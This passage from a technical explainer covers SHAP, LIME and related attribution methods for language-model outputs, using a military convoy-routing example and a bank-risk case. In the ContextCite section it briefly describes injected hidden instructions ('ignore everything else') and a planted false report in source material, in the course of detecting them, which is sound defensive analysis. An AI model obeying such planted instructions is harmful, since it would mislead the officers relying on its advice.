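Still, a score of 0 for the drone image is correct if the question is whether the model would have given the same advice without the drone flight. Zheng and Raskutti (2026) argue in *MinShap* that measuring how much an input contributes and testing whether it is redundant are separate tasks. For the second task, they replace Shapley's average with the smallest contribution the input makes across all orders. For the convoy table, this gives 0, 0 and 0.10, the same scores as removing one report at a time.

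SHAP scores by themselves do not show whether two inputs are redundant. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) proves this with two identical players who each receive half the gain, although either could produce all of it alone. In the convoy chart, two bars of 0.20 could come from two redundant reports, either of which would raise the probability by 0.40 on its own, or from two unrelated reports that each raise it by 0.20. A commander might therefore take the bars for independent confirmation, even if the driver had only repeated what the drone crew said over the radio.

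If a tester treats the two landslide reports as one input, that input scores 0.40 and the forecast scores 0.10. This is probably the most useful chart for the officer, but someone has to notice first that the reports overlap. The scores also depend on how the tester chooses to divide the prompt, which SHAP does not determine.

### When there are too many combinations

Each input can be present or absent, so *n* inputs have 2ⁿ combinations. Three reports need 8 measurements, ten need 1,024 and twenty need more than a million. Sarpong and Commey consider exact calculation generally infeasible above about 20 inputs. The limit is lower for language models because each run takes a lot of computation, and *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) gives six retrieved documents as an example of a feasible number. TreeSHAP calculates exact values quickly for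 models made of decision trees, but it relies on their branching structure, which language models lack.

One way to avoid the problem is to average the contributions over a random sample of orders. This estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is correct on average, and its typical error shrinks with the square root of the sample size. In the convoy example, the drone image adds either 0.40 or nothing, with equal probability. An average over 100 random orders would typically be off by about 0.02, and halving that error would take 400 orders. Random variation in the model's answers adds further error.

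Lundberg and Lee's own method, KernelSHAP, estimates all the scores at once by regression. It looks for the values of $\phi_i$ that bring the sum $g(z)$ as close as possible to the measured outputs. For each combination it squares the difference between the two, multiplies the square by a weight, and minimises the total. The weight is

$$\pi(z)=\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|z|}\,|z|\,(n-|z|)}$$

where |*z*| is the number of inputs present and the tall bracket counts the combinations of that size. The weight is infinite when no inputs or all inputs are present, so the sum has to match those two outputs exactly. Among the rest, combinations that are nearly empty or nearly full weigh the most. With ten inputs, a combination with one input present weighs 0.1 and a combination with five weighs about 0.0014. Nearly empty and nearly full prompts show most directly what one input does by itself or on top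 of everything else.

With three inputs, all six partial combinations have a weight of 1/3. If the tester fixes $\phi_0$ at 0.40 and makes the scores add up to 0.50, the regression gives 0.20, 0.20 and 0.10, as before. But the fitted sum predicts a probability of 0.60 with the drone image alone, when the measured value is 0.80, and 0.70 with the drone image and the forecast, when the measured value is 0.90. A plain sum of scores cannot represent two reports that repeat each other, so correct Shapley values can still be poor predictors of what happens when a report is missing.

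Lundberg and Lee proved that the regression returns the exact Shapley values if it includes every combination. In practice, the software runs the model on only a sample of combinations. In Lundberg and Lee's tests on decision trees with 10 and 100 inputs, KernelSHAP needed fewer model runs to reach a given accuracy than sampling orderings of the inputs did. *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* (2026) also finds that KernelSHAP generally needs less computation. It notes that the estimates approach the true values as the sample grows, though nobody knows whether they are unbiased. Leverage SHAP, a newer variant by Musco and Witter, solves the same regression but chooses its sample differently. According to *RelShap* (2026), its accuracy is provably guaranteed. LIME also fits a weighted sum but uses different weights, so it can give different results for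 the same table.

### What stands in for a missing report

The tester made a report absent by deleting it from the prompt. Whatever stands in for an absent input is called the baseline, and other choices are possible. Naudot and colleagues also use deletion. They point out that even an empty text is a valid input for a language model, so its output has to be measured rather than assumed to be zero. In the convoy example, the model already recommends north 40 per cent of the time without any reports. The query, the standing instructions and the model's training all contribute to that 0.40, and the scores don't explain any of it. If the model tended to favour whichever route the query named first, that tendency could be part of the 0.40 without showing up in the scores.

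Another option is to replace a passage with neutral text. Chen and Guo (2026), in *Shapley in Context*, used a model that rates the tone of financial news from −1 to 1. A sentence reporting strong quarterly earnings scored about 0.94, while the neutral baseline, which reported only a financial statement for the year, scored about −0.04. Of the difference, the word "strong" received 0.95, "earnings" 0.05 and the mention of the quarter −0.02, which seems sensible.

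Neutral text is harder to find for the convoy. The words "southern road clear", for example, would themselves be a reason to go south. If the tester replaced the drone image with them, the score would compare a landslide report with a clear-road report, but the officer probably wants to compare it with no report.

*Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (Lu, 2025) shows how replacing a word can distort scores. A model had classified the film review "plot is fun but confusing" as negative. To measure what "plot" contributed, the method replaced it with other words that fitted the sentence. The model gave "plot is fun but brief" a 0.03 probability of being negative, but gave "practice is fun but brief" 0.51. "Practice" had a strong effect of its own, which the method then counted against "plot". The method often misjudged the rank of "plot" and "but", whether it drew substitutes at random or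 to suit the context.

An officer may have good reason to choose a different baseline. Suppose headquarters had the driver's report yesterday, and the officer wants to know what this morning's reports changed. The baseline should then be a prompt that contains the driver's report, for which the probability of north is already 0.80. Against that baseline, the drone image scores 0 and the forecast 0.10. These scores are as correct as the earlier ones, but they measure only the effect of this morning's reports. Sundararajan and Najmi describe a similar choice in lending. An applicant who has been refused a loan can't change their age, so a baseline with the same age gives all the credit to things they can change.

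### Inputs that go together

Many uses of SHAP, especially with tables of numbers, fill in an absent input from other cases in the data. The two main methods are the marginal version, which draws the value at random and ignores the inputs still present, and the conditional version, which draws it from cases that resemble those inputs. The two always agree when the inputs are independent, but reports about the same road are rarely independent. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* points out that documents that software retrieves for a single query tend to overlap.

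The marginal version can create situations that hardly ever occur. It might replace today's drone image with one from a dry week in June, so that the prompt describes both a clear road and a landslide. The scores would then depend partly on how the model handles contradictions.

The conditional version avoids this but can credit an input the model never used. Suppose the driver's report stayed in the database and never reached the prompt, and that drone images and drivers' reports always agree about landslides. The driver's report could then be used to predict the drone image, and so the model's answer. With the same starting probability of 0.40, the conditional version would give each landslide report 0.20, as before, while the marginal version would give the drone image 0.40 and the driver's report 0. Sundararajan and Najmi found the same effect in data on 442 diabetes patients. Their model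 ignored seven of its ten inputs, yet the conditional version gave those seven non-zero scores.

That is a serious flaw for an investigator who wants to know what the model relied on. But *InstaSHAP* (2025) cites earlier findings that the alternatives to the conditional version put too much emphasis on the model's formula and too little on the patterns in the data. An intelligence analyst who wants to know which sources carry relevant information might reasonably prefer the conditional version. It is harder to calculate, though, because the way the inputs vary together is usually unknown, and *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that it has to be approximated. For free-text reports, that would mean estimating what the drone image would probably have shown, given what the driver wrote.

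Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version but often assumed independent inputs to make the calculation manageable, and KernelSHAP uses the marginal version by default. Two vendors could therefore both supply "SHAP values" for the same recommendation and give the driver's report different scores. Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that this variety makes the uniqueness result meaningless in practice. That slightly overstates the problem, because the result still rules out arbitrary divisions of credit once somebody has fixed the inputs and the baseline, though a contract would have to specify both.

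### What the scores do not mean

The 0.90 in the convoy table is the probability that the model recommends the northern route, not the probability that the route is safer. Similarly, the drone image's score of 0.20 doesn't measure whether the image is accurate. If the drone and the driver had both mistaken another road for the southern one, the scores would be the same. A report with a high score is worth checking before the convoy leaves, because an error in it could change the recommendation.

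The scores also don't measure cause and effect in the world. Deleting a report and running the model again is an experiment on the model, so it can show what caused the output to change but not what would happen on the road. Sarpong and Commey warn that people often confuse the two, and that attributions support causal conclusions only under assumptions that researchers rarely state. Suppose a planner sees 0.40 for the landslide reports together and 0.10 for the forecast, and decides that clearing the landslide would help the southern route four times as much as waiting for dry weather. That conclusion could be wrong, because the rain may have caused the landslide, and more rain could cause another after the road is cleared.

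## LIME: fitting a simple model around one recommendation

SHAP divides up the whole difference in output between a prompt that contains every report and one that contains none. LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, describes how a model behaves close to one particular input. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the method. It relies on the idea that a simple formula can imitate a complicated model in a small region even when no simple formula fits the whole model, much as a flat map can be accurate for a town but would badly distort a continent. LIME uses only the model's inputs and outputs, so it works with any model that a tester can run many times. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) surveys its many variants and reports that more than 21,000 papers had cited LIME by January 2025.

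An early example shows why LIME caught on, because it exposed a problem that a high test score had hidden. Ribeiro and colleagues had a program that sorted online discussion posts into atheism and Christianity and got 94 per cent of its test posts right. LIME's explanation of one post gave weight to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training posts, and 99 per cent of those came from the atheism group. On a separate collection of web pages about the two subjects, the program was right only 57 per cent of the time.

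LIME's creators also deliberately trained a program to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Of 27 students who saw some of its answers, 10 trusted it. After LIME highlighted the snow, only 3 did. But snow is easy to recognise as a bad reason for calling a husky a wolf, and the students had all studied machine learning.

### From altered copies to coefficients

A tester first divides the input into parts that a person can understand, such as words, passages or patches of an image. LIME then makes copies of the input with randomly chosen parts removed and runs the model on each. It gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original. Finally, it fits a weighted sum of the parts to the model's outputs, and the coefficients of that sum are the explanation.

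Ribeiro and colleagues express this as a search for the best simple formula:

$$\xi(x)=\underset{g\in G}{\arg\min}\;\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g)$$

Here *x* is the input, *f* is the model and *g* is a candidate formula from a family *G*, usually weighted sums. The expression "arg min" picks the *g* that makes the rest as small as possible. The first term measures how badly *g* imitates the model near *x*:

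$$\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)=\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl[f(z)-g(z')\bigr]^2$$

Each *z* is an altered copy, and *z′* is a list of ones and zeros that records which parts it still has. The sum squares the gap between the model's output and the formula's, so large misses cost much more than small ones. The closeness weight is

$$\pi_x(z)=\exp\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

where *D* is the distance between the copy and the original and σ is the width of the neighbourhood. A copy at distance σ has a weight of 0.37, and one twice as far away has a weight of about 0.02. With a small width, only copies that are nearly identical to the original matter.

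The second term, Ω(*g*), penalises complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues make it infinite for any formula that uses more than *K* parts, which keeps the explanation sparse, meaning it has few enough parts to read. Checking every set of *K* parts would take too long, so LIME picks them with the Lasso, a type of regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero, and then recalculates the coefficients of the parts it keeps.

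Unlike KernelSHAP, LIME does not force the scores to add up to the full change in the output. Its intercept, the constant in the sum, can account for part of the output, and the simple model may not fit the rest exactly.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged two limits. First, the chosen parts may be unable to express what the model relies on. If a program labels brownish photographs "retro", no single patch of the picture is responsible. The same problem arises with the convoy system that favoured whichever route the query named first, because no report contains the order of the routes. Second, the model's behaviour may be too irregular, even close to the input, for any weighted sum to match it. A tester can still measure the mismatch on the altered copies, and Ribeiro and colleagues suggested showing it to the user.

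### Deleting words and reports

*An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) describes how the standard text version of LIME makes altered copies of a text by removing words. For each copy, the software draws a random number between one and the number of distinct words in the text, picks that many of those words at random, and deletes every occurrence of each. It makes 5,000 copies by default. Knab and colleagues note that some versions replace the words with a placeholder such as "UNK" instead of deleting them.

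If the drone report and the driver's report both contain the word "landslide", deleting every occurrence removes it from both, and its score can reflect the fact described in both reports. This fails if the driver instead wrote "the hillside has come down". Deleting single words can also reverse a sentence's meaning, as when "trucks could not pass" loses its "not". For the convoy, it makes more sense to delete whole reports, which gives the same eight combinations as before.

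### The convoy table, solved again

For the second convoy request, with its two reports of one landslide (R and D) and its forecast of rain (W), LIME looks for four numbers in the sum

$$g=\beta_0+\beta_R z_R+\beta_D z_D+\beta_W z_W$$

where each *z* is 1 if the report is present and 0 if it is missing.

If the tester weights all eight combinations equally, each coefficient is the average change from adding that report to the four combinations of the other two. The drone image adds 0.40 to the two combinations without the driver's report and nothing to the two with it, so its coefficient is 0.20. The driver's report also gets 0.20, and the forecast gets 0.10. The average output is 0.75, and each report is present in half of the combinations, so the intercept is 0.75 − 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.50. For the full prompt, the formula predicts 0.50 + 0.20 + 0.20 + 0.10 = 1.00, but the model gives 0.90. The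 other seven predictions are also off by exactly 0.10.

These coefficients equal the SHAP values for this table, but they would not for every table. Suppose the forecast had also reported the landslide, so that any one of the three reports raised the probability by 0.40 and the others added nothing. SHAP would then give each report 0.13, and this fit would give each 0.10.

If the tester counts only the full prompt and the three copies that each lack one report, the four measurements determine the four unknowns exactly. The coefficients equal the scores from removing one report at a time, which are 0 for each landslide report and 0.10 for the forecast. The intercept is 0.80. This formula matches all four prompts, but it predicts 0.80 for an empty prompt, when the model gives 0.40. The explanation gives the landslide no weight because no copy in this neighbourhood lacks both reports of it.

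LIME's text version gives a third answer at its default settings. Mardaoui and Garreau derived a formula for the coefficients that LIME approaches as the number of copies grows. With three reports, a copy missing one report has a closeness weight of 0.76, a copy missing two has 0.24, and the empty prompt has almost none. With these weights, every report scores about 0.17.

Among copies with two reports, those that include the forecast produce a higher probability (0.90 against 0.80), because a second landslide report adds nothing. Among copies with one report, the forecast produces a lower probability than a landslide report (0.50 against 0.80). The first gap is a third as large as the second but counts about three times as much, so the two nearly cancel.

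| Copies that count | Drone image | Driver's report | Forecast | Intercept | Prediction for the full prompt (model: 0.90) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight, equally | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Full prompt and the three that lack one report | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Default settings of the text version | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.53 | 1.03 |

The last prediction is not a valid probability. In the text version of LIME, every random copy of the prompt lacks at least one part, so the complete prompt, which LIME is supposed to explain, hardly affects the fit.

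A vendor could supply any of these three charts and truthfully label it LIME. The choice of neighbourhood determines whether the landslide seems to be the main reason, an equal reason or no reason at all. Mardaoui and Garreau know of "no principled way" to choose the neighbourhood's width, and in one of their experiments, changing it turned the coefficient of the word "came" from negative to positive. They also proved that LIME gives sensible results for some simple models, such as small decision trees, where it assigns large coefficients to the words that determine the output. Those results don't carry over to language models, which are far more complex.

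### How much the scores change between runs

With only three reports, a tester can run all eight combinations instead of using random copies, but the model's own randomness still causes error. If the tester runs each prompt 100 times, the estimate of a true probability of 0.90 will typically be off by about 0.03. In the narrow neighbourhood, the forecast's score is the difference between two such estimates, so its score of 0.10 would typically be off by 0.05. With all eight combinations, the error is closer to 0.03 because the fit averages over more runs.

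A prompt with hundreds of words has far too many combinations to run, so LIME uses only a sample of altered copies, and its explanation can vary with the sample. In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) used LIME to explain one tumour diagnosis 100 times, with 1,000 altered copies each time. The model, patient and settings stayed the same. Each time, LIME listed the five most important of 30 measurements, but only three appeared consistently.

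LIME's explanations were much less consistent for a neural network that predicted sepsis from 600 inputs covering 24 hours of hospital records. Zhou and colleagues measured the overlap between two runs by dividing the number of inputs that appeared in both lists by the number that appeared in either. For the top five inputs, the overlap averaged 0.26 for one patient and 0.18 for another. Two lists of five that share two inputs would score 0.25. Even the most important input usually changed from one run to the next.

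Their remedy is to keep adding copies until a statistical test indicates that another LIME run would probably select the same inputs. With up to 100,000 copies, the overlap for the top five rose to 1.0 for the first patient and 0.78 for the second. That is feasible for a small network but requires much more computation for a language model, where each copy needs at least one full model run. *BayLIME* (2020) points out that these model runs take up most of LIME's time, and that using fewer makes repeated explanations less consistent. More copies also can't break a tie. The two landslide reports have identical effects, so a chart with room for only one might show the drone image on one LIME run and the driver's report on the next.

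More recent results are less alarming, at least for small tables of data. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) used both LIME and KernelSHAP to explain the same 120 predictions about people's incomes. The model had 12 inputs, and LIME used 5,000 copies. As a share of all the scores, LIME's score for age varied about five times as much between runs as KernelSHAP's. But the order of the inputs hardly changed. On a scale where 1 means an identical order, two LIME runs typically scored 0.944 and two KernelSHAP runs 0.997, and the top three inputs were typically the same. Having few inputs probably explains much of the difference from the sepsis results. Patel did not give the two methods equal computation, so the comparison applies only to these settings.

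Patel also found that LIME's formula often matched the model poorly, a weakness that testers would miss if they checked only whether repeated runs gave the same explanation. For the median prediction, the formula reproduced only about 55 per cent of the variation in the model's outputs on the altered copies, and for a fifth of the explanations it reproduced less than half. The narrow neighbourhood in the convoy table has the reverse problem, because the formula fits perfectly but leaves out the landslide.

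When Patel replaced exact ages with a few broad bands, without retraining the model, KernelSHAP's score for age changed by more than its normal variation between runs in all six versions of the test. LIME's score did so in only two. That doesn't make LIME more reliable, because its larger random variation can hide a real change and its intercept can absorb one. Likewise, if a convoy system passed on "heavy rain" instead of "40 millimetres", the forecast's SHAP score might change even if the recommended route stayed the same.

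### When methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation tools at work. Of these, 22 almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They mostly worried about whether the methods picked the same top inputs, put them in the same order and gave them the same sign. All but one said the sizes of the scores were not comparable across methods.

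Krishna and colleagues then compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four methods that use gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in each input. The amount of disagreement depended heavily on the data. For a neural network that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of their 11 top-ranked words in the same position. For photographs divided into large regions, LIME and KernelSHAP ranked the regions very similarly, with a correlation of 0.90. Words are smaller and more numerous than these regions, which leaves more room for disagreement. Scores for whole reports may therefore vary less between methods than scores for single words, although the convoy table shows a serious conflict with only three reports. The news model was also a much older and smaller kind of network than today's language models.

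The paper's most worrying finding is how people chose between conflicting explanations. Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of charts to 25 researchers and engineers and asked which one they would rely on. When participants saw a disagreement and KernelSHAP was one of the options, they chose it two-thirds of the time. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's theory or how recently it had been published, and another third were that the chart matched their intuition. Choosing by intuition favors whichever explanation seems plausible, so an officer who did the same would pick the chart that confirmed what they already thought about the road.

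Fourteen of the participants had encountered conflicting explanations in their own work. Seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the conflict, and only two proposed measuring which explanation matched the model better. The paper's headline figure, that 86 per cent used arbitrary rules or did not know what to do, refers to 12 of these 14 people. The sample is small, and the study predates the current generation of models.

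Later work has tried to use disagreement between explanation methods or reduce it. *XALIGN* (2026) displays two versions of SHAP and LIME side by side and treats conflicts between them as a sign that an analyst should look more closely before acting. That is sensible, but the paper puts too much confidence in agreement. KernelSHAP and the equally weighted version of LIME agree perfectly on the convoy, yet neither shows that one landslide report would have been enough. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes agreement between explanation methods one of the goals in training the model. This might make the model easier to explain, but it would also weaken agreement as evidence, because the developer would have trained for it.

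Sarpong and Commey argue that it usually makes no sense to ask which of two conflicting explanations is correct, because the methods define importance differently. The first two convoy charts conflict for this reason. One averages over every combination of reports, the other shows the effect of losing a single report, and both are accurate. But when two LIME runs with identical settings rank different inputs first, the conflict is only noise. Testers can tell these cases apart by repeating each method several times before comparing it with another.

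An officer who sees only one chart can't make any of these checks. Suppose the officer has the narrow chart, which shows the forecast at 0.10 and both landslide reports at 0. An hour before departure, the forecast changes to dry weather. The officer concludes that there is no longer any reason to go north and sends the convoy south, towards the landslide. The equally weighted chart would have prevented that mistake but could cause another. If the drone crew withdrew their image, the officer might think the case for the northern route was much weaker, although the driver's report alone would keep the probability at 0.90.

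In both situations, the officer would learn more by removing every report of the fact in doubt and rerunning the model. The model still recommends north with probability 0.80 without the forecast, but the probability falls to 0.50 when both landslide reports are removed.

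## Applying attribution to language models

The convoy tables explained a single number, the share of runs in which the model recommended the northern route. But a language model produces text, so before SHAP or LIME can explain its answers, someone has to turn them into a number and divide the prompt into parts. Sarpong and Commey treat both as open choices. The parts can be tokens, sentences, documents or the standing instructions, and the number can be the probability of one token, the probability of a whole text or a measure of whether the answer is correct.

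### Which parts, and which number

Token scores give the most detail. They could show that the "40" in "40 millimetres of rain" affected the model's output, which would help an engineer who suspects that the model misread the figure. But a prompt has hundreds of tokens, and deleting one can turn a sentence into nonsense. Document scores are easier to act on, because an officer can phone the driver or ask for another drone flight. However, they can hide a conflict within a document that sentence scores would reveal. If the driver describes the landslide and adds that a crew has started to clear it, the two sentences may push the output in opposite directions and leave the driver's report with a score near zero.

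The choice of which number to explain can change the chart even more. Suppose the model answers the second convoy request with "A landslide has blocked the southern road, so take the northern route." The earlier tables explained the option chosen, which is probably what the officer cares about most. But explaining the option takes many runs of each combination and ignores the reason the model gave.

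A tester who can see the model's probabilities might explain the word "northern" instead. By the time the model reaches that word, it has already written that the southern road is blocked, so it would almost certainly write "northern" whatever the reports contain. If the tester removes reports but keeps the start of the answer, every report scores about zero. Those scores are correct, but they only measure how much the reports affect a word that grammar and consistency already make almost certain, which no officer would ask about.

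Explaining the probability of the whole sentence avoids this problem, but the attributions then also depend on the sentence's wording. If only the driver wrote that the road was "blocked", removing the driver's report makes a sentence containing that word less likely, even if the model would still recommend north in other words.

Another approach is to let the model write a new answer each time the input changes and measure how similar it is to the original. If the original is "Take the northern route", software that compares texts may rate "Take the southern route" as close because only one word differs. It may rate "Rain will slow the trucks in the south, so go north" as less similar, although the recommendation is the same. A report that reverses the decision could then get a lower attribution score than one that only changes the reason.

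The scores also depend on which option the tester asks about. Chen and Guo used a classification model from Meta to sort companies into six industries. For the sentence "The company is a leading AI lending marketplace", the word "AI" scored 0.55 for technology and −0.31 for finance, while "lending" scored −0.22 for technology and 0.48 for finance. With only two routes, each score for south is the score for north with the sign reversed. If the model could also recommend waiting a day, the forecast might score 0.10 for north, −0.30 for south and 0.20 for waiting. A chart with one bar for the forecast would therefore need a label to show which option the score is for.

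### Shapley's principles when answers are random

Shapley's proof assumes that a group of players always earns the same amount. A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, and Naudot and colleagues worked out how this affects Shapley's axioms. They left out the additivity axiom because they never combine games. Their llmSHAP has several variants, which differ in how many combinations of inputs they run and whether they reuse the answers.

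| Variant | Efficiency | Symmetry | Dummy | Calls for ten reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New answer every time a combination comes up | No | Yes | Yes | 10,240 |
| One stored answer per combination | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1,024 |
| Sliding window of three reports | No | No | Yes | 64 |
| Removing one report at a time | No | Yes | Yes | 11 |

Efficiency fails in the first variant because the calculation uses each intermediate combination twice, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Suppose the tester adds the drone image, then the driver's report, then the forecast. The value for the prompt with only the drone image is added in the first step and subtracted in the second. If the tester measures 0.82 the first time and 0.77 the second, the two values don't cancel, and the contributions add up to 0.55 instead of the actual rise of 0.50.

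Symmetry and the dummy axiom still hold, but only in a weak sense. They guarantee that a report scores zero if the tester observes no change whenever it is added. When answers are random, even a report that the model ignores will usually seem to change something, so the guarantee rarely applies. Naudot and colleagues do not claim that testers are likely to observe no change.

Storing one answer per combination restores all three principles and, in this example, needs a tenth of the calls. It does so by freezing the randomness, and Naudot and colleagues warn that this may make the model seem steadier to users than it is. Averaging several answers per combination reduces the noise but doesn't restore the efficiency principle if the tester draws new answers at each step. Storing and reusing the averages, as in the convoy table, reduces the noise and restores efficiency, though each average takes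 many calls.

The sliding window reduces the number of model calls by varying only a few neighbouring reports at a time and keeping the others in the prompt. A report's score is the average of its scores in the windows that include it. With a window of two and the reports in the order drone image, driver, forecast, the convoy scores are 0.20, 0.10 and 0.10. The two landslide reports have identical effects, but the driver's report scores half as much because of its position. If the forecast is between them, no window removes both landslide reports, and the scores become 0 for each of them and 0.10 for the forecast. Anyone using this method should put related reports next to each other.

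Naudot and colleagues compared the variants by giving gpt-4.1-mini lists of symptoms and asking for the most likely disease. Each symptom was one input, and the value to be explained was how similar in meaning an answer was to the answer for the full list. They treated the first variant as the standard and measured how closely the others' scores matched it. The stored-answer variant stayed closest as the number of symptoms changed. Agreement was erratic when symptoms were removed one at a time, and a window of three fell in between. Running time grew exponentially with the number of symptoms for the first two variants and roughly in proportion to it for the others.

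Small windows lost less accuracy than might be expected given their savings, which is encouraging for long prompts. But the experiment used one model at a low temperature, and the timings come from only two runs for each number of symptoms. The standard used for comparison was based on randomly sampled answers, so even a perfect method would not have matched it exactly.

### Explaining an answer that already exists

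The variants of llmSHAP have the model write a new answer for each combination. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, took a cheaper route that later work still uses for comparison. Their method keeps the original answer and measures how likely the model would be to write the same text again after losing some sentences of its source material. It is close to the equally weighted version of LIME, except that it fits the sum to

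$$\log\frac{p(R\mid C_v,Q)}{1-p(R\mid C_v,Q)}$$

where *R* is the original response, *Q* is the query and $C_v$ is the source material with only the sentences that copy *v* keeps. The logarithm stretches out probabilities near 0 and 1, so the fitted sum can't predict an impossible value such as the 1.03 in the LIME table. It also changes how much each report counts. If the tester explains the convoy recommendation on this scale, raising the probability of north from 0.80 to 0.90 counts twice as much as raising it from 0.40 to 0.50, and the forecast's share of the SHAP total grows from 20 to 26 per cent.

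ContextCite uses the Lasso, as LIME does, because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 altered copies were enough for a source text of 98 sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the method on two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, using questions about Wikipedia articles, questions that needed several documents, and news summaries. With 32 copies, ContextCite matched or beat the alternatives at finding sentences whose removal made the answer less likely. One alternative, reading off the weights the model gives each token internally, worked nearly as well for Llama but poorly for Phi.

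Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish sources that cause a statement from sources that support it. Suppose the driver writes that a crew has cleared the landslide, and the model misreads this as a report of a new landslide. A search for supporting sources would find nothing, but their method, ContextCite, should identify the misread sentence. It also ranked hidden instructions, such as an order to ignore everything else, at the top in more than 95 per cent of tests. A planted report about a damaged bridge would be harder to catch, because it could score highly and still look like ordinary evidence.

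ContextCite needs the model's token probabilities, which many commercial providers do not reveal, and it must run the model again for every altered copy. *TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) avoids these reruns by replacing the language model with a much simpler predictor. It stores every token of the source text with a list of numbers that represents the words before it. To explain a token in the answer, it finds the places in the source where the preceding words are most similar to those before the answer token, and checks whether the same token comes next. The Shapley values of this predictor can be computed exactly and quickly.

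TokenShapley did well at matching parts of an answer to the passages that human annotators had marked. On 1,319 answers built from quotations, it found the right passage 92.5 per cent of the time with Llama, against 83.9 per cent for a method that compares the model's internal representations. On another 197 answers, the figures were 82.2 and 70.8 per cent. It only narrowly beat ContextCite on questions about Wikipedia pages, with a combined accuracy score of 0.417 against 0.412.

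However, these tests mostly measure whether a passage supports the answer, not whether the model used it. Xiao and colleagues also removed the top-ranked sentences from news articles and measured how much less likely the original summary became. This test comes closest to measuring reliance, and ContextCite with 64 copies did better on it for both models. TokenShapley also depends on exact matches, so a report that describes the landslide in other words gets no credit for the word "landslide", even if the recommendation depended on that report.

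*MaxShapley* (2025) scores the sources behind a search engine's written answer without generating any new answers. A language model splits the answer into key points and rates how well each source supports each point, and ordinary software then calculates the Shapley values from those ratings. An officer could use these values to check the evidence for a recommendation, but not to find out whether the model would have recommended something else without that evidence.

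### Scoring a bank's risks

Chen and Guo's largest experiment is closer to a staff officer's work because it involves long documents and ends in a judgment. They gave GPT-5.2 the risk section of a company's annual report and asked for a score from 0 (no risk) to 10 (extremely high risk). They treated each risk heading and all the text under it as one input, and used empty text in place of a missing heading. They repeated the calculation 30 times and averaged the results.

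For Silicon Valley Bank's 2022 report, the model gave an average score of 10.0. The bank collapsed in March 2023.

| Heading | Mean score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Credit | 4.04 | 3.92–4.15 |
| Market and liquidity | 2.75 | 2.65–2.85 |
| Operational | 1.02 | 0.94–1.10 |
| Legal, compliance and regulatory | 1.01 | 0.93–1.08 |
| Strategic, reputational and other | 0.96 | 0.89–1.03 |
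| General | 0.22 | 0.20–0.25 |

The intervals show that 30 runs were enough to estimate the averages precisely. Chen and Guo's view that the results also suggest the method captured the causes of the collapse is less convincing. By their own account, the bank failed mainly because rising interest rates cut the value of its long-term securities while depositors withdrew their money. Those risks fall mostly under market and liquidity, which came second. GPT-5.2 also appeared years after the collapse and may well have recognised the bank, so some of the credit given to a heading could reflect details that identify the bank rather than the risks described there. A military planner who tests a system on a famous past operation would face the same problem.

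### Two seconds a call

Six headings have 64 combinations, which is manageable, but each additional input doubles the number. With one two-second call per combination, ten passages need 1,024 calls and about 34 minutes. Twenty passages need 1,048,576 calls and about 24 days, which is too late for a decision about the convoy. If the tester needs 100 runs of each combination to estimate a probability, even ten passages take more than two days. Sending 100 calls at once would cut the 24 days to about six hours, but the customer would still pay for a million calls.

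| Method | Ten passages | Twenty passages |
|---|---|---|
| Every combination | 1,024 calls, 34 minutes | 1,048,576 calls, 24 days |
| Ten sampled combinations per passage | 100 calls, 3 minutes | 200 calls, 7 minutes |
| Sliding window of three | 64 calls, 2 minutes | 144 calls, 5 minutes |
| Five groups of passages | 32 calls, 1 minute | 32 calls, 1 minute |
| Removing one passage at a time | 11 calls, 22 seconds | 21 calls, 42 seconds |

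*Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* recommends ten sampled combinations per document as a rule of thumb for KernelSHAP, and finds that accuracy falls substantially with few samples. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports that sampled scores for individual tokens vary significantly when only the random seed changes. It proposes training a second model to predict the Shapley values directly, so that new explanations require no further calls to the original model. This makes sense for a program that sorts thousands of similar texts. If a platform replaces its language model every few months, however, someone would have to retrain the second model each time, and the officer would see only predicted Shapley values.

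Grouping reports makes the calculation exact again, but for fewer inputs. It also shows how much the model relied on a fact that several reports share, as the combined landslide score did earlier. However, a group's score doesn't show which report mattered, and two reports with opposite effects can cancel out.

Some ways to reduce computation don't affect the attribution scores. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (2026) points out that many systems can process the shared beginning of a set of prompts once and reuse the result. If the standing instructions and the query come first and only the reports at the end change, each call has less text to process, though the model still has to generate its answer. The paper also suggests using smaller models, but an explanation of a small model's answers may not apply to the large model that advised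 the officer.

### The same crisis, asked again

All these methods assume that the model responds to the prompt in a stable way. Studies of military crises give reason to check that assumption first.

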